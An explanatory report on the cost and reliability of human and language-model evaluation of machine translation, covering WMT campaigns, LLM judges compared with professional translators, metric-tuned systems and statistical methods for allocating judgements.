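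To test repeatability, Khashabi and colleagues had workers judge the same model's answers to 360 science questions on three different weekdays. The average score varied between days by no more than its margin of error. Like Riley and colleagues, they found that collecting one judgement per item gave more precise results than collecting three judgements per item on a third as many items. The test covered only one model and one task, always at 10 a.m. Pacific time, so it does not show whether scores would stay the same over months as the workforce changed.

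GENIE received about 50 submissions from ten groups, which would cost between $17,500 and $30,000 at the revised prices. GENIE was built on the leaderboard platform of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 announced on its *Leaderboards* page that it would archive the platform in mid-May 2025, keeping past results visible but accepting no new submissions. The notice doesn't mention GENIE by name, but the leaderboard has probably closed with the rest.

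### Finding people for every language

A permanent team of annotators could learn the protocol well and work under close supervision, but no team can cover every language. WMT's plans for 2026 list 23 language pairs with 19 target languages. They include three small languages new to the competition: Ladin and Ligurian, spoken in Italy, and Northern Sámi, spoken in northern Scandinavia.

WMT thanks 15 partners for sponsoring or carrying out test translations and human evaluation. They include technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Tencent, the crowd-work company Toloka, and several universities. Other partners are institutions that specialise in one language, such as the Istitut Ladin Micurà de Rü and the Council for Ligurian Linguistic Heritage. Organisers may have to rely on such institutions for Ladin or Ligurian, because ordinary agencies and crowd platforms have few or no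 suitable people. The list includes no Sámi institution, and WMT does not state which partner covers which language.

Some of the sponsors also develop translation systems. They provide the money and staff that make a large evaluation possible, but they have an interest in its result. Organisers therefore need to hide the systems' names from annotators and settle the rules before seeing any scores.

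Demand is also very uneven. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), a paper on annotation software, reports that 158 annotators worked on WMT's 2025 evaluation over two months. If the work took 2,700 hours, as in the earlier estimate for a typical year, each annotator would have worked about 17 hours on average. Few people could make a living from that, so annotators need other customers for the rest of the year. An agency or platform can combine work from many customers for a fee.

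The organiser gives up some control in return. In the 2019 summarisation project, Scale AI recruited the labellers, tested them on questions with known answers, and discarded the work of those who did badly. For a short project, these tests and discarded answers could cost more than the labels the customer received. Customers did not see this process, so they could not tell how much of their money paid for usable judgements or how strict the selection was.

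### Workers who use language models

An organiser who hires people online may also be paying for language model output. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated an earlier summarisation task on Mechanical Turk. They used workers' keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model. Workers had an incentive to use one because they could finish more tasks and earn more.

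The task was to write summaries, which language models do easily. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other kinds of work, so it is not an estimate of how many annotators let a model choose their scores. The result applies most directly to organisers who pay crowd workers to write references or content units. The figure is also more than three years old, and language models have since become much better and more widely used.

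If many annotators did use the same model, hiring more of them would not correct the resulting bias. Suppose that people think system A is 4 points better than system B, while a popular language model prefers B by 2 points. If 40% of the annotators copy the model's scores, the measured gap will settle at:

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6 points

The usual checks might not reveal the problem. Agreement between labellers may even rise, as it did when translators started from the same software-generated marks. A current language model would probably rate a deliberately damaged translation below the original, and so pass the test designed to catch careless workers.

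Recording how people work gives better evidence. Annotators normally need time to read a long passage before scoring it, and they usually revise a summary as they type it. But these records are not conclusive, since a determined worker can wait before answering or retype a model's text by hand. Regular contact and hourly pay, as in OpenAI's 2020 project, give workers less reason to rush but do not prevent them from using a model. An organiser who needs certainty would have to supervise the work directly, which is practical only for small studies.

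### Papers without human evaluation

Many researchers do not pay anyone to judge their translations. Zouhar and Kocmi examined papers with "translation" or "MT" in their titles from three major conferences in 2025. After setting aside papers that had no need for human evaluation, they found that 55 of the remaining 80 or so (68%) did not report any. They compare this with a 2021 review by Marie, Fujita and Rubino, which found none in at least 85% of 769 papers.

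The two figures do not prove that practice has improved. The newer count leaves out papers that did not need human judges, and it includes even very small evaluations. If the omitted papers are included, only 24% of the 108 had a human evaluation, and many of these used their own protocol or did not describe it properly.

Cost and a lack of suitable annotators explain some of the missing evaluations, but Zouhar and Kocmi also blame software that is hard to set up. Their tool, Pearmut, supports DA, MQM and ESA, with one or several translations on a screen. It also handles tutorials and attention checks, assigns texts to annotators, and tests whether differences between systems are significant.

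To measure the set-up time, they asked five language-technology researchers to prepare, complete and analyse a tiny evaluation with each of five tools.

| Tool | Average time | Researchers who gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Pearmut | 11 minutes | 0 |
| Label Studio | 19 minutes | 0 |
| Factgenie | 20 minutes | 1 |
| Potato | 23 minutes | 2 |
| Appraise, the tool WMT has long used | 25 minutes | 2 |

The averages leave out the researchers who gave up, so they understate how difficult the last three tools were. But the evaluation contained only two source texts, and Pearmut's developers designed the test. Running a real campaign also requires formatting the data and giving annotators access to a server, which still takes some technical skill.

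Pearmut saved annotators little or no time. Ten bilingual speakers judged 540 translations with ESA, averaging 124 seconds per item in Pearmut and 145 in Appraise, a difference within the margin of error. They found Pearmut clearer and less tiring to use, however. A researcher whose evaluation needs 52 hours of judging will therefore still have to pay for about 52 hours, even if setup takes minutes instead of an afternoon.

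## Language models as judges of translations

Better software saves an organiser little money as long as people do the judging. A language model can judge a translation for between 0.2 and 4 cents. In *Beyond Prompts*, Dmitry Popov and colleagues, most of them at the technology company Yandex, compared several models with human judges at three levels of skill. They found that language models matched professional translators at finding errors, for a small fraction of the price. But the result is strongest for one language pair, and WMT's 2025 rankings show that automatic scores can mislead when developers have trained their systems on similar scores.

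### People and models on the same translations

Popov and colleagues took 300 English passages from WMT's 2024 and 2025 test sets, with two Russian translations of each. The 600 translations came from 14 sources, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, Yandex's translation service, and human translators. They chose difficult passages whose translations differed, so judges had to notice small differences between mostly good translations.

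Four kinds of judge evaluated them:

- Three professional translators judged each translation. They came from a pool of 35 who had passed an editing test and an interview.
- Assessors, from a pool of 82, were native Russian speakers with advanced English who did not need any training in translation.
- WMT's annotators had already marked the translations with ESA.
- Language models received written instructions and two worked examples.

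The professionals, assessors and models used RATE, the protocol from *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*. Under RATE, a judge marks error spans, rates each from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical), and scores accuracy and fluency separately. To calculate MQM scores, the researchers ignored errors rated 1 and counted those rated 2 or 3 as minor and those rated 4 or 5 as major.

The professionals saw both translations of a passage. Assessors judged the translations in two ways, seeing either both or only one. The most expensive automatic judge combined three models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each listed errors, and Claude Opus 4.6 then merged the lists.

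### What 10,000 judgements cost

The researchers estimated the cost of judging 10,000 translations once each by scaling up the hours their annotators had worked. Dividing the estimated hours by 10,000 gives the time per translation, and dividing the estimated cost by those hours gives the hourly rate.

| Judge | Cost | Hours | Minutes per translation | Implied hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translator | $48,920 | 3,542 | 21 | $14 |
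| Assessor, one translation in view | $6,865 | 1,717 | 10 | $4 |
| Assessor, two in view | $6,500 | 1,625 | 10 | $4 |
| Three models, merged | $1,720 | – | – | – |
| One model | $20–$385 | – | – | – |

The merged models cost about a quarter as much as the assessors and one twenty-eighth as much as the professionals. The hourly rates are approximate. The paper states that professionals earned about twice the assessors' wage, but these figures imply three and a half times.

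The median times were 14 minutes for professionals and 5 for assessors. The averages are well above these because some translations took far longer than most. An organiser who budgeted 14 minutes per translation would run out of money after about two thirds of the translations.

The human costs depend heavily on a country's wages, but the price of using a model would stay much the same, so using models saves more where wages are higher. At the illustrative £40 an hour, the professionals' 3,542 hours would cost about £142,000.

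The difference in cost between human annotators and models is much smaller for a quicker protocol. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that ESA annotators took 68 seconds per segment for English–Russian, and between 23 and 101 seconds for other language pairs. At 68 seconds each, 10,000 judgements take 190 hours. Even at the professionals' rate of $14 an hour, that costs about $2,600, one and a half times as much as the merged models.

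The prices also exclude the human work needed to set up and test the models. Three professional judgements of each of the 600 translations would cost about $8,800 at the study's rates, five times the price of judging 10,000 with the merged models. An organiser pays this only once per language pair, so it matters less in a large project. Human evaluation also has set-up costs for each language.

### Accuracy at each price

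To measure how well a judge found errors, Popov and colleagues compared its marks with those of two professionals. A mark counted as a match if it overlapped with a professional's mark by at least one character, and each mark could be matched only once. Precision is the share of the judge's marks that had a match, and recall is the share of the professional's marks that the judge found. F1 combines them:

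F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The merged models had a precision of 45.8% and a recall of 60.3%, which gives an F1 of 52.1. The researchers scored the third professional in the same way to find out how well professionals agreed with one another. The last column of the table shows how often a judge's MQM scores favoured the same translation of a passage as the professionals' did.

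| Judge | Cost per 10,000 | F1 for errors | Major errors found | Better translation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translator | $48,920 | 45.5 | 65% | 75.3% |
| Assessor, two in view | $6,500 | 42.8 | 56% | 68.0% |
| Assessor, one in view | $6,865 | 37.7 | 50% | 65.0% |
| WMT annotator | – | 20.6 | 27% | 42.7% |
| Three models, merged | $1,720 | 52.1 | 82% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $385 | 47.9 | 68% | 74.7% |
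| Claude Opus 4.6 | $345 | 47.3 | 72% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | $85 | 48.7 | 75% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $20 | 43.4 | 62% | 68.0% |

Merging helped most with finding errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone chose the better translation almost as often as the professionals and more often than the merged models, at less than a quarter of the merged models' price. Gemini 3 Flash, the cheapest model, improved from 68.0% to 73.3% when given both translations at once. But with only 300 pairs of translations, each percentage in the last column has a margin of error of about 5 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

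WMT's annotators were precise but missed most of the errors, with a recall of 12%. Their result of 42.7% is below the 50% expected by chance, probably because annotators who mark few errors often give two translations the same score.

The models' results still depended on the quality of the human-annotated examples in their instructions. Professionals annotated 96 translations to supply such examples, discussing their disagreements until they agreed. With detailed instructions but no worked examples, GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 39.3. Adding examples from WMT's ESA marks lowered this to 37.0 on average, while adding two well-chosen examples from the professionals' set raised it to 44.8. Four examples were no better than two, so an organiser needs only a handful of judgements for the instructions but should pay for good ones.

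When GPT-5.4 rather than Claude Opus 4.6 merged the three lists, F1 fell to 48.0, slightly below what GPT-5.4 scored alone. Adding two more models to the original three lowered F1 to 50.3. The researchers compared these arrangements on the same 600 translations they used for the final results, which tends to inflate the best arrangement's score.

### Scoring higher than the experts

A model can agree with professionals more than they agree with one another without being a better judge. Suppose a translation has 5 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Each professional notices each obvious error 80% of the time and each subtle one 20% of the time, so they mark 4 + 2 = 6 errors on average. The number of errors that two professionals both mark is, on average:

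5 × 0.8² + 10 × 0.2² = 3.6

Their F1 is therefore about 3.6 / 6, or 60%. Suppose a model always marks the 5 obvious errors and nothing else. On average, it matches 4 of a professional's 6 marks, so its F1 is about 2 × 4 / (5 + 6), or 73%. The model scores higher than the professionals even though it never finds a subtle error. Three professionals together would find about half of the subtle errors.

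In the Yandex study, the merged models marked more errors than the professionals, not fewer, so this example does not match the study exactly. But it shows that a judge can exceed the level of agreement between experts without being more accurate than they are. The merged models' precision was 45.8%, so on average more than half of their marks matched nothing in a given professional's list. Some of those marks may be real errors that the professional missed, and others may be false alarms.

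The matching rule also helps the models, because they tend to mark longer stretches of text than people do, and longer marks are more likely to overlap with someone else's. Under a stricter rule that gives credit in proportion to the overlap, the professionals' F1 falls to about 40 and the three main single models' to between 35 and 40. When GPT-5.4 decided which marks described the same error, the professionals scored 53 and the merged models 56, but GPT-5.4 was partly judging its own work. The models are clearly good at finding errors, but whether they are better than professionals depends on what counts as a match.

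### Experts who see a model's report

Professionals could partly answer this question by checking the models' extra marks. An appendix to *Beyond Prompts* describes a similar test on 600 other English–Russian translations. One group of professionals marked errors unaided, then revised their work after reading the merged models' reports. A second group had the reports from the start.

| Judge | Errors marked per translation | Major errors | Accuracy score | Fluency score |
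|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, unaided | 5.60 | 1.00 | 76.6 | 74.8 |
| First group, after reading the report | 7.04 | 1.11 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| Second group, with the report from the start | 6.00 | 1.03 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| Merged models | 8.09 | 0.78 | 60.2 | 59.7 |

The first group marked 26% more errors after reading the reports and lowered their scores. They still marked fewer errors and gave much higher scores than the models did, so they did not simply copy the models.

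However, the reports may not have caused the increase. In Riley and colleagues' study of re-annotation, professionals marked about 20% to 30% more errors after revising their own MQM annotations, so a second look alone could explain a rise of 26%. The second group, who read the translation and the report together, marked only slightly more errors than the first group had marked unaided. But the two groups had different people in them, so that comparison is weak too. A better test would include a group that revised its work without a report.

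The appendix also did not measure whether the added marks were correct, so the professionals may have adopted some of the models' mistakes, as with AI-assisted ESA.

### Results for other language pairs

Popov and colleagues also applied the judges they had developed for English–Russian to five other language pairs, using existing WMT annotations. The table gives the judges' F1 for finding errors and, for comparison, that of a second human annotator.

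| Language pair | Protocol of the human marks | Second annotator | GPT-5.4 | Three models, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | MQM | 42.9 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| English–German | MQM | 35.7 | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| Czech–German | ESA | 27.2 | 28.3 | 30.4 |
| English–Italian | ESA | 22.6 | 19.4 | 18.2 |
| English–Chinese | ESA | 16.7 | 18.3 | 16.1 |

The models did well against MQM marks, but the advantage of merging almost disappeared. Merging costs about 20 times as much as using GPT-5.4 alone, and it clearly improved F1 only for Czech–German. An organiser should therefore test one cheap model before paying for three.

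Results against ESA marks were weaker. For English–Italian, the merged models found 70% of the errors the annotator had marked, compared with 26% for the second annotator, but only about one in ten of the models' marks had a match. Since ESA annotators mark few errors, some of the unmatched marks may be real errors. Simpler instructions adapted from ESA's guidelines gave a higher F1 than the merged models for all three ESA language pairs, so a judge designed for a thorough protocol may not best predict the results of a quicker one.

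When choosing the better translation, the merged models agreed with the annotator in 45% to 67% of cases across the five pairs, and the second annotator agreed in 41% to 69%. The models were therefore about as good as another annotator, but that is a low standard for the three ESA pairs.

### Systems tuned to the metric

The accuracy figures and prices don't show what happens when developers use automatic judges to improve their systems. In 2025, WMT published an automatic ranking before the human one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combined five automatic scores for most language pairs. Two came from language models acting as judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, and three from metrics trained to predict human scores. The organisers warned that the ranking might favour systems tuned to such metrics, including those that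 generate several translations and use a metric to pick one.

A small system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later evaluated. In the human ranking, it shared first place for only two pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, alone or tied, for 14.

The table shows some of the largest changes. It leaves out human translations and ranks the systems by average score, although neighbouring systems often scored too close together to tell apart.

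| Translation from English into | System | Automatic place | Human place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 7 |
| Japanese | In2x | 2 | 12 |
| Japanese | Mistral-Medium | 10 | 3 |
| Russian | GemTrans | 7 | 14 |
| Russian | Claude 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15 | 2 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it to earn high scores from two automatic judges. One was a larger version of a metric in WMT's automatic ranking, and the other used the same judging method as WMT's two language models. The organisers suggest that this training may explain its fall. It was still a good system for its size, and the best of the small, open systems in ten language pairs. The training probably improved its translations, but raised its automatic scores by more than the improvement justified.

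Tuning does not explain every change. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect. Human annotators gave each of the top four systems in the automatic ranking less than 4 points out of 100. As a judge, GPT-4.1 gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 points and its own translations 84, while human annotators gave 3 and 77 respectively. GPT-4.1 ranked the two systems in the right order but hardly penalised the wrong dialect.

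The automatic ranking also decided which systems people would evaluate. WMT had the budget for about 18 per language pair, and the other systems kept their automatic ranks in the official results. IRB-MT came 22nd in the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic and qualified for human evaluation only because WMT reserved places for small, open systems. Human annotators ranked it sixth among the machine systems. Some of the larger systems that people did not evaluate, such as Qwen3-235B, may also have been much better than their official ranks suggest.

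### WMT's tests of automatic metrics

WMT tests metrics by comparing their scores with those from its human evaluation. WMT (2026) released the test set for its latest round on 23 July, with entries due on 2 August. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 metrics and model judges for the 2025 round in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*.

Agreement on system rankings measures whether a metric's scores and the human annotations support the same conclusion about each pair of systems, taking into account how certain each conclusion is. A metric that used only the source text, not the translation, scored 0.51, so chance level is roughly 0.51. For single segments, agreement is how often a metric's scores and an annotator's judgments matched on which of two translations was better, or on the translations being equal. The table covers the 14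 language pairs with reference translations.

| Metric | Ranking all systems | Ranking systems unlikely to be tuned to metrics | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Claude 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| chrF, which counts character sequences shared with a reference | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| COMET-22, trained on human scores | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 were among the best at ranking translation systems. COMET-22 became clearly more accurate when Lavie and colleagues removed systems that developers might have tuned to metrics, while the results for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 hardly changed. This may be because fewer developers had trained systems on the two models' scores, in which case the models' advantage could shrink as more do so. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

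Both models were worse at judging single segments than chrF, a simple program that costs almost nothing to run. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this. The texts were longer and harder than in earlier years, and the models had plain instructions without the worked examples that helped considerably in the Yandex study. Stronger models have also come out since. But the result is a reason to test a model before using it to decide which individual translations need correction.

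Model judges also missed some complete failures, which Lavie and colleagues defined as translations that a human annotator scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they chose the cut-off score that identified these failures best. In Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, a second annotator had an F1 of 78 for finding them, compared with 61 for Claude 4 and 39 for GPT-4.1. In Egyptian Arabic, the second annotator reached 98 and Claude 4 reached 77. The metric that was not given the translation reached 76, because failures were so common. In Icelandic, where output in the wrong language was not the main problem, both models did slightly better than the second annotator.

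Human scores are not always reliable either, so a language model that disagrees with them may be right. Serbian has two alphabets, and annotators gave some translations very low scores merely for using the Latin one, although Serbian readers know both. An experienced researcher who checked the Serbian annotations for Kocmi and colleagues found that annotators had missed some non-existent words and marked some correct passages as errors.

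WMT's test of error marking gave a much less favourable result than the Yandex study. A second annotator had an average F1 of 47, while the best automatic system reached 13. Without the four languages in which systems often used the wrong language, dialect or alphabet, the averages are 27 and 11.

The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because WMT compared marks character by character, while the Yandex study's main measure counted marks as matching if they shared at least one character. The WMT entries also used different models and instructions, and most of WMT's human marks came from the quicker ESA protocol. Model judges are less suited to locating errors precisely than to ranking systems, where an organiser can also correct their bias with a smaller sample of human judgements.

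## Getting more from a fixed number of judgements

WMT's organisers cannot pay people to judge every translation, so they choose which ones people will see. In 2025 they used automatic metrics to rank the weakest-looking systems and had people judge the rest, on texts they expected to be difficult. For 2026 they planned to have people judge almost every system, with fewer judgements for the weak ones. Two studies on WMT's data measure what an organiser can gain without buying more judgements, one by moving judgements from weak systems to strong ones and the other by combining a few human scores with many automatic ones.

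### Choosing difficult texts

WMT's 2025 campaign covered 60 systems. Developers submitted 36, and the organisers collected translations from 24 language models and popular online services. According to Kocmi and colleagues, people evaluated about half of the 30 language pairs, on texts from four or five domains. The organisers used more complex source texts than before and developed a technique for sampling difficult ones.

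Judging easy texts does little to show which system is better, because every good system translates them well. Suppose two systems both translate half of the texts perfectly. On the other half, system A is 4 points better on average, and the differences have a spread of 28 points. Over all the texts, the gap is 2 points and the spread about 20. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting the difference between the systems takes about 780 texts, or about 380 if annotators judge only difficult texts. The saving in money is smaller, because annotators take longer on a segment with errors than on one without.

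The 4-point gap between the two systems on the difficult texts is also twice what users would find on ordinary texts. A company that mostly translates simple product descriptions might see no difference.

An organiser can also skip translations that contain no errors, as in the trial of ESA with software assistance. WMT (2026) added a competition for programs that identify error-free segments. A segment counts as error-free if annotators gave it at least 85 points and marked no errors. The scoring method gives no credit to a program that gives the same answer for every segment. The organisers' main aim is to find translations that a company can publish without a human check.

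### Judging strong systems more often

An automatic ranking can exclude a good system from human evaluation, as WMT's nearly did with IRB-MT in 2025. An organiser can avoid this by letting early human scores decide how many more judgements each system gets. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar and colleagues propose a simple procedure:

1. Annotators judge every system on the same few texts (five in the simulations).
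2. A program ranks the systems by their scores so far.
3. The program draws the next system to judge at random, with a probability proportional to 1/rank. The leader is therefore twice as likely to come up as the system in second place, and ten times as likely as the one in tenth.
4. An annotator judges that system's translation of the next text on a fixed list. The program updates the ranking and draws again, until the budget runs out.

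Every system works through the same list, so any two systems have as many texts in common as possible, which makes comparing them more precise.

The table shows how this would divide 2,000 judgements among 20 systems if the ranking stayed the same throughout.

| Rank | Judgements with equal shares | Judgements with 1/rank sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 533 |
| 2 | 100 | 269 |
| 3 | 100 | 181 |
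| 10 | 100 | 58 |
| 20 | 100 | 31 |

The two leading systems now share 269 texts instead of 100. If their score differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the smallest gap that the evaluation can detect with 80% power falls from 5.6 points to 3.4. For the two weakest systems, which share only 31 texts, the smallest detectable gap rises to 10.1 points.

The leader also needs 533 different texts, more than the 400 in a typical WMT test set. The method therefore makes better use of annotators' time only if the organiser has enough texts.

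The 1/rank rule follows from how much the organiser cares about each system. Suppose each system has an importance weight w, and the organiser wants to make the weighted sum of the systems' variances as small as possible:

sum of w × s² / n

Here s is the spread of a system's scores, assumed equal for all systems, and n is the number of times annotators judge it. One more judgement of a system reduces its part of the sum by about w × s² / n². If this reduction is larger for one system than for another, moving a judgement from the second to the first lowers the sum. The best division therefore makes the reduction equal for all systems, which happens when n is proportional to √w. Zouhar and colleagues set w to 1/rank², which makes n proportional to 1/rank. If all systems matter equally, each gets the same number of judgements.

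The rule ignores how far apart the systems are, so it keeps paying for judgements of the leading system even when it is already far ahead. Zouhar and colleagues also tested a method that picks the judgement that should add the most certainty to the ranking. It performed about as well, and it can handle a system added late, because the new system's score is very uncertain and the method will choose it often. They prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard even when all the scores are already known, so no known method can do it quickly for large evaluations and organisers have to rely on approximate rules.

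### How much the ranking improves

Zouhar and colleagues tested these rules on data from 37 WMT campaigns, which averaged 15 systems and 570 texts. They simulated evaluations using only some of the recorded human scores and compared the resulting rankings with those from all the scores, over a range of budgets and with 100 random runs.

The measure is a version of Kendall's tau that weights each pair of systems by the product of their importance weights. Swapping first and second place is penalised about 2,000 times as heavily as swapping ninth and tenth. With 15 systems, a ranking that is correct except for a swap of the top two scores only 0.29.

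Average agreement was 0.924 with equal shares and 0.951 with 1/rank sampling. If the only possible error were swapping the top two systems, it would occur in about 11% of evaluations with equal shares and 7% with 1/rank sampling. 1/rank sampling did as well as a procedure that looked up the complete scores before choosing each judgement, so a more sophisticated rule would probably add little. In artificial data with 50 systems and 500 texts, agreement rose somewhat more, from 0.92–0.94 to 0.97–0.98.

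These figures show only how well a smaller evaluation reproduces a full one, not whether the full ranking was right.

### Correcting for difficulty

If some systems get more judgements than others, plain averages are fair only when the texts come in random order. For example, if annotators judge two difficult texts and then two easy ones, but judge system B only on the first two, B's average will be lower than that of an equally good system judged on all four.

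| Text | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (difficult) | 60 | 62 |
| 2 (difficult) | 64 | 66 |
| 3 (easy) | 90 | not judged |
| 4 (easy) | 94 | not judged |
| Average of the scores | 77 | 64 |

B was 2 points better on both shared texts, yet its average is 13 points lower. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by assuming that each score has three parts:

score = system quality + text difficulty + noise

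A more difficult text has a lower difficulty value, because it lowers every system's score. A program finds the values that best fit the observed scores and uses them to fill in the missing ones. Here it predicts 92 and 96 for B on the easy texts, which brings B's average to 79 and puts it ahead of A.

This correction lets an organiser choose the order of the texts. The table gives the average agreement with the full ranking for several orders.

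| Order of texts | Equal shares | 1/rank, plain averages | 1/rank, corrected for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| Easiest first | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
| Hardest first | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| Hardest for their cost first | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.962 |

Starting with the hardest texts helped very little by itself. Most of the benefit came from starting with difficult texts that were also quick to read. An organiser who divides the judgements equally among systems can use this order too, and the improvement from 0.924 to 0.942 requires no change in how annotators work.

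The figure of 0.962 may be hard to reach in practice. The researchers estimated difficulty from the scores of MetricX, an automatic metric, and cost from annotation times. The organiser of a new campaign would not have those times and would have to predict them, for example from the length of each text. The correction also assumes that a difficult text lowers every system's score by the same amount, but a text full of slang might lower one system's score much more than another's.

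### What happens to the weak systems

Ranking the top systems more precisely makes the ranking of the bottom systems less precise. When Zouhar and colleagues gave every pair of systems the same weight, agreement with the full ranking fell slightly, from 0.892 with equal shares to 0.885 with 1/rank sampling. More aggressive methods reduced it further, to 0.853 for sampling in proportion to 1/rank² and 0.834 for dropping the worse half of the systems after each round. Dropping systems also ranked the top ones less accurately than 1/rank sampling did.

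One standard method improved both measures slightly. It chooses the system with the highest sum of its average score and a bonus that is larger for systems with fewer judgements. Agreement was 0.943 with the extra weight on leading systems and 0.898 without it. An organiser who wants both the full ranking and the winner to be dependable might prefer this method, although Zouhar and colleagues do not include it among those they prove will reach the correct ranking with enough judgements.

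The loss matters most to developers of weak systems. A university group whose system ranks 18th may want to know whether this year's version is better than last year's, but it can rarely tell from 30 judgements.

Annotators may also become stricter during the campaign as the program selects more and more good translations, so a system judged late would score lower than it would have earlier. This effect could not appear in the simulations, because they reused scores from campaigns without such sampling. Contrastive ESA should help, since the annotator judges several translations of a text at the same time. An organiser could also insert a few fixed translations at intervals to see whether their scores fall, much as Stiennon and colleagues did with summaries.

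Unequal sampling can also make a public leaderboard easier to manipulate. Zouhar and colleagues, citing *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), warn that developers may exploit this by testing systems privately. They call for full transparency about how a leaderboard allocates its judgements.

### WMT's 2026 campaign

Zouhar and colleagues confirm that WMT used dynamic sampling in its live evaluation in 2026, so the method is no longer limited to simulations. The annotation software Pearmut already supports it, and WMT planned to combine it with Contrastive ESA, which reduces the time per judgement.

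WMT (2026) also planned to spend less on reference translations. Many language pairs would have no human reference, and for the others the organisers encouraged translators to edit machine output instead of starting from scratch. This is a sensible place to save, because references are less necessary when annotators judge against the source. But edited output can keep the machine's wording and errors, which makes it less suitable for reference-based automatic metrics.

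The test also became harder because each text came with instructions, for example to use a formal tone, follow a glossary or preserve a file format. Annotators would count a failure to follow them as an error. This may help to separate good systems that make few ordinary mistakes, but annotators have more to check, so each judgement probably takes longer.

### Adding automatic scores to human ones

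Dynamic sampling uses only human scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adds automatic scores without assuming they are correct. It adapts prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a small set of reliable measurements with a large set of easily produced predictions.

Suppose people judge two systems' translations of L texts, and a metric scores both systems on those texts and on U others. For each text, let h be system A's human score minus system B's, and let m be the same difference in the metric's scores. The estimated gap between the systems is:

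λ × (average m on the U unjudged texts) + average of (h − λ × m) on the L judged texts

The first part is the metric's estimate of the gap, based on many texts. The second part is a correction, measured on texts that have both metric and human scores. λ sets how much influence the metric has, and at λ = 0 only the human scores count.

If the judged texts are a random sample, the metric's average gap should be the same on the judged and unjudged texts, apart from chance. The two metric terms then cancel on average and leave the human gap, even if the metric is badly biased. For example, if a developer has trained system A to score well on the metric and it gets 10 extra points on every text, the first part rises by 10λ and the second falls by 10λ, so their sum doesn't change.

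The metric helps by showing whether the judged texts happened to favour one system. The variance of the estimate is:

(var(h) − 2λ × cov(h, m) + λ² × var(m)) / L + λ² × var(m) / U

This is smallest when:

λ = cov(h, m) / ((1 + L/U) × var(m))

Putting that value back gives:

variance = var(h) / L × (1 − r² × U / (L + U))

where r is the correlation between h and m. When there are many more unjudged texts than judged ones, the last factor is close to 1 − r². A human evaluation of N texts has a variance of var(h) / N, so the combined method needs only (1 − r²) × N human-judged texts for the same precision. The share of human work saved is therefore about r². A correlation of 0.5 saves 25%, and one of 0.7 saves 49%.

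Suppose people judge 200 texts, and the metric scores those and 1,800 others. The human gaps have a spread of 20 points, the metric's gaps have a spread of 10, and their correlation is 0.5. The best λ is then 0.9.

| Measurement | Gap in favour of A |
|---|---|
| Human scores, 200 judged texts | 3.0 |
| Metric, the same 200 texts | 4.5 |
| Metric, 1,800 unjudged texts | 3.5 |

The combined estimate is:

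0.9 × 3.5 + (3.0 − 0.9 × 4.5) = 2.1 points

A's lead on the metric was larger for the judged texts than for the others, which suggests that the judged texts suited A unusually well. The estimate therefore falls from 3.0 to 2.1. The adjusted estimate has a standard error of 1.24 points, compared with 1.41 for the human scores alone. To get the same precision without the metric, the organiser would have to pay for judgements of 258 texts instead of 200.

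A more precise estimate does not always make a result significant. With human scores alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points, so A appears better. The combined interval is narrower, from −0.3 to 4.5, but it includes zero.

### How much work the metrics saved

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and between about 1,100 and 2,000 texts. They treated the gap calculated from the complete human scores as the truth. Then they repeatedly drew 20 to 200 texts with human scores and 800 without, and checked how close the estimates came to it.

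For each metric, they also averaged the squared correlation across all pairs of systems. The table shows the resulting savings in human judgements. BLEU is an older program that counts word sequences shared with a reference.

| Dataset | Best metric | Best metric without a reference | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
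| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 6.9% | 4.3% |

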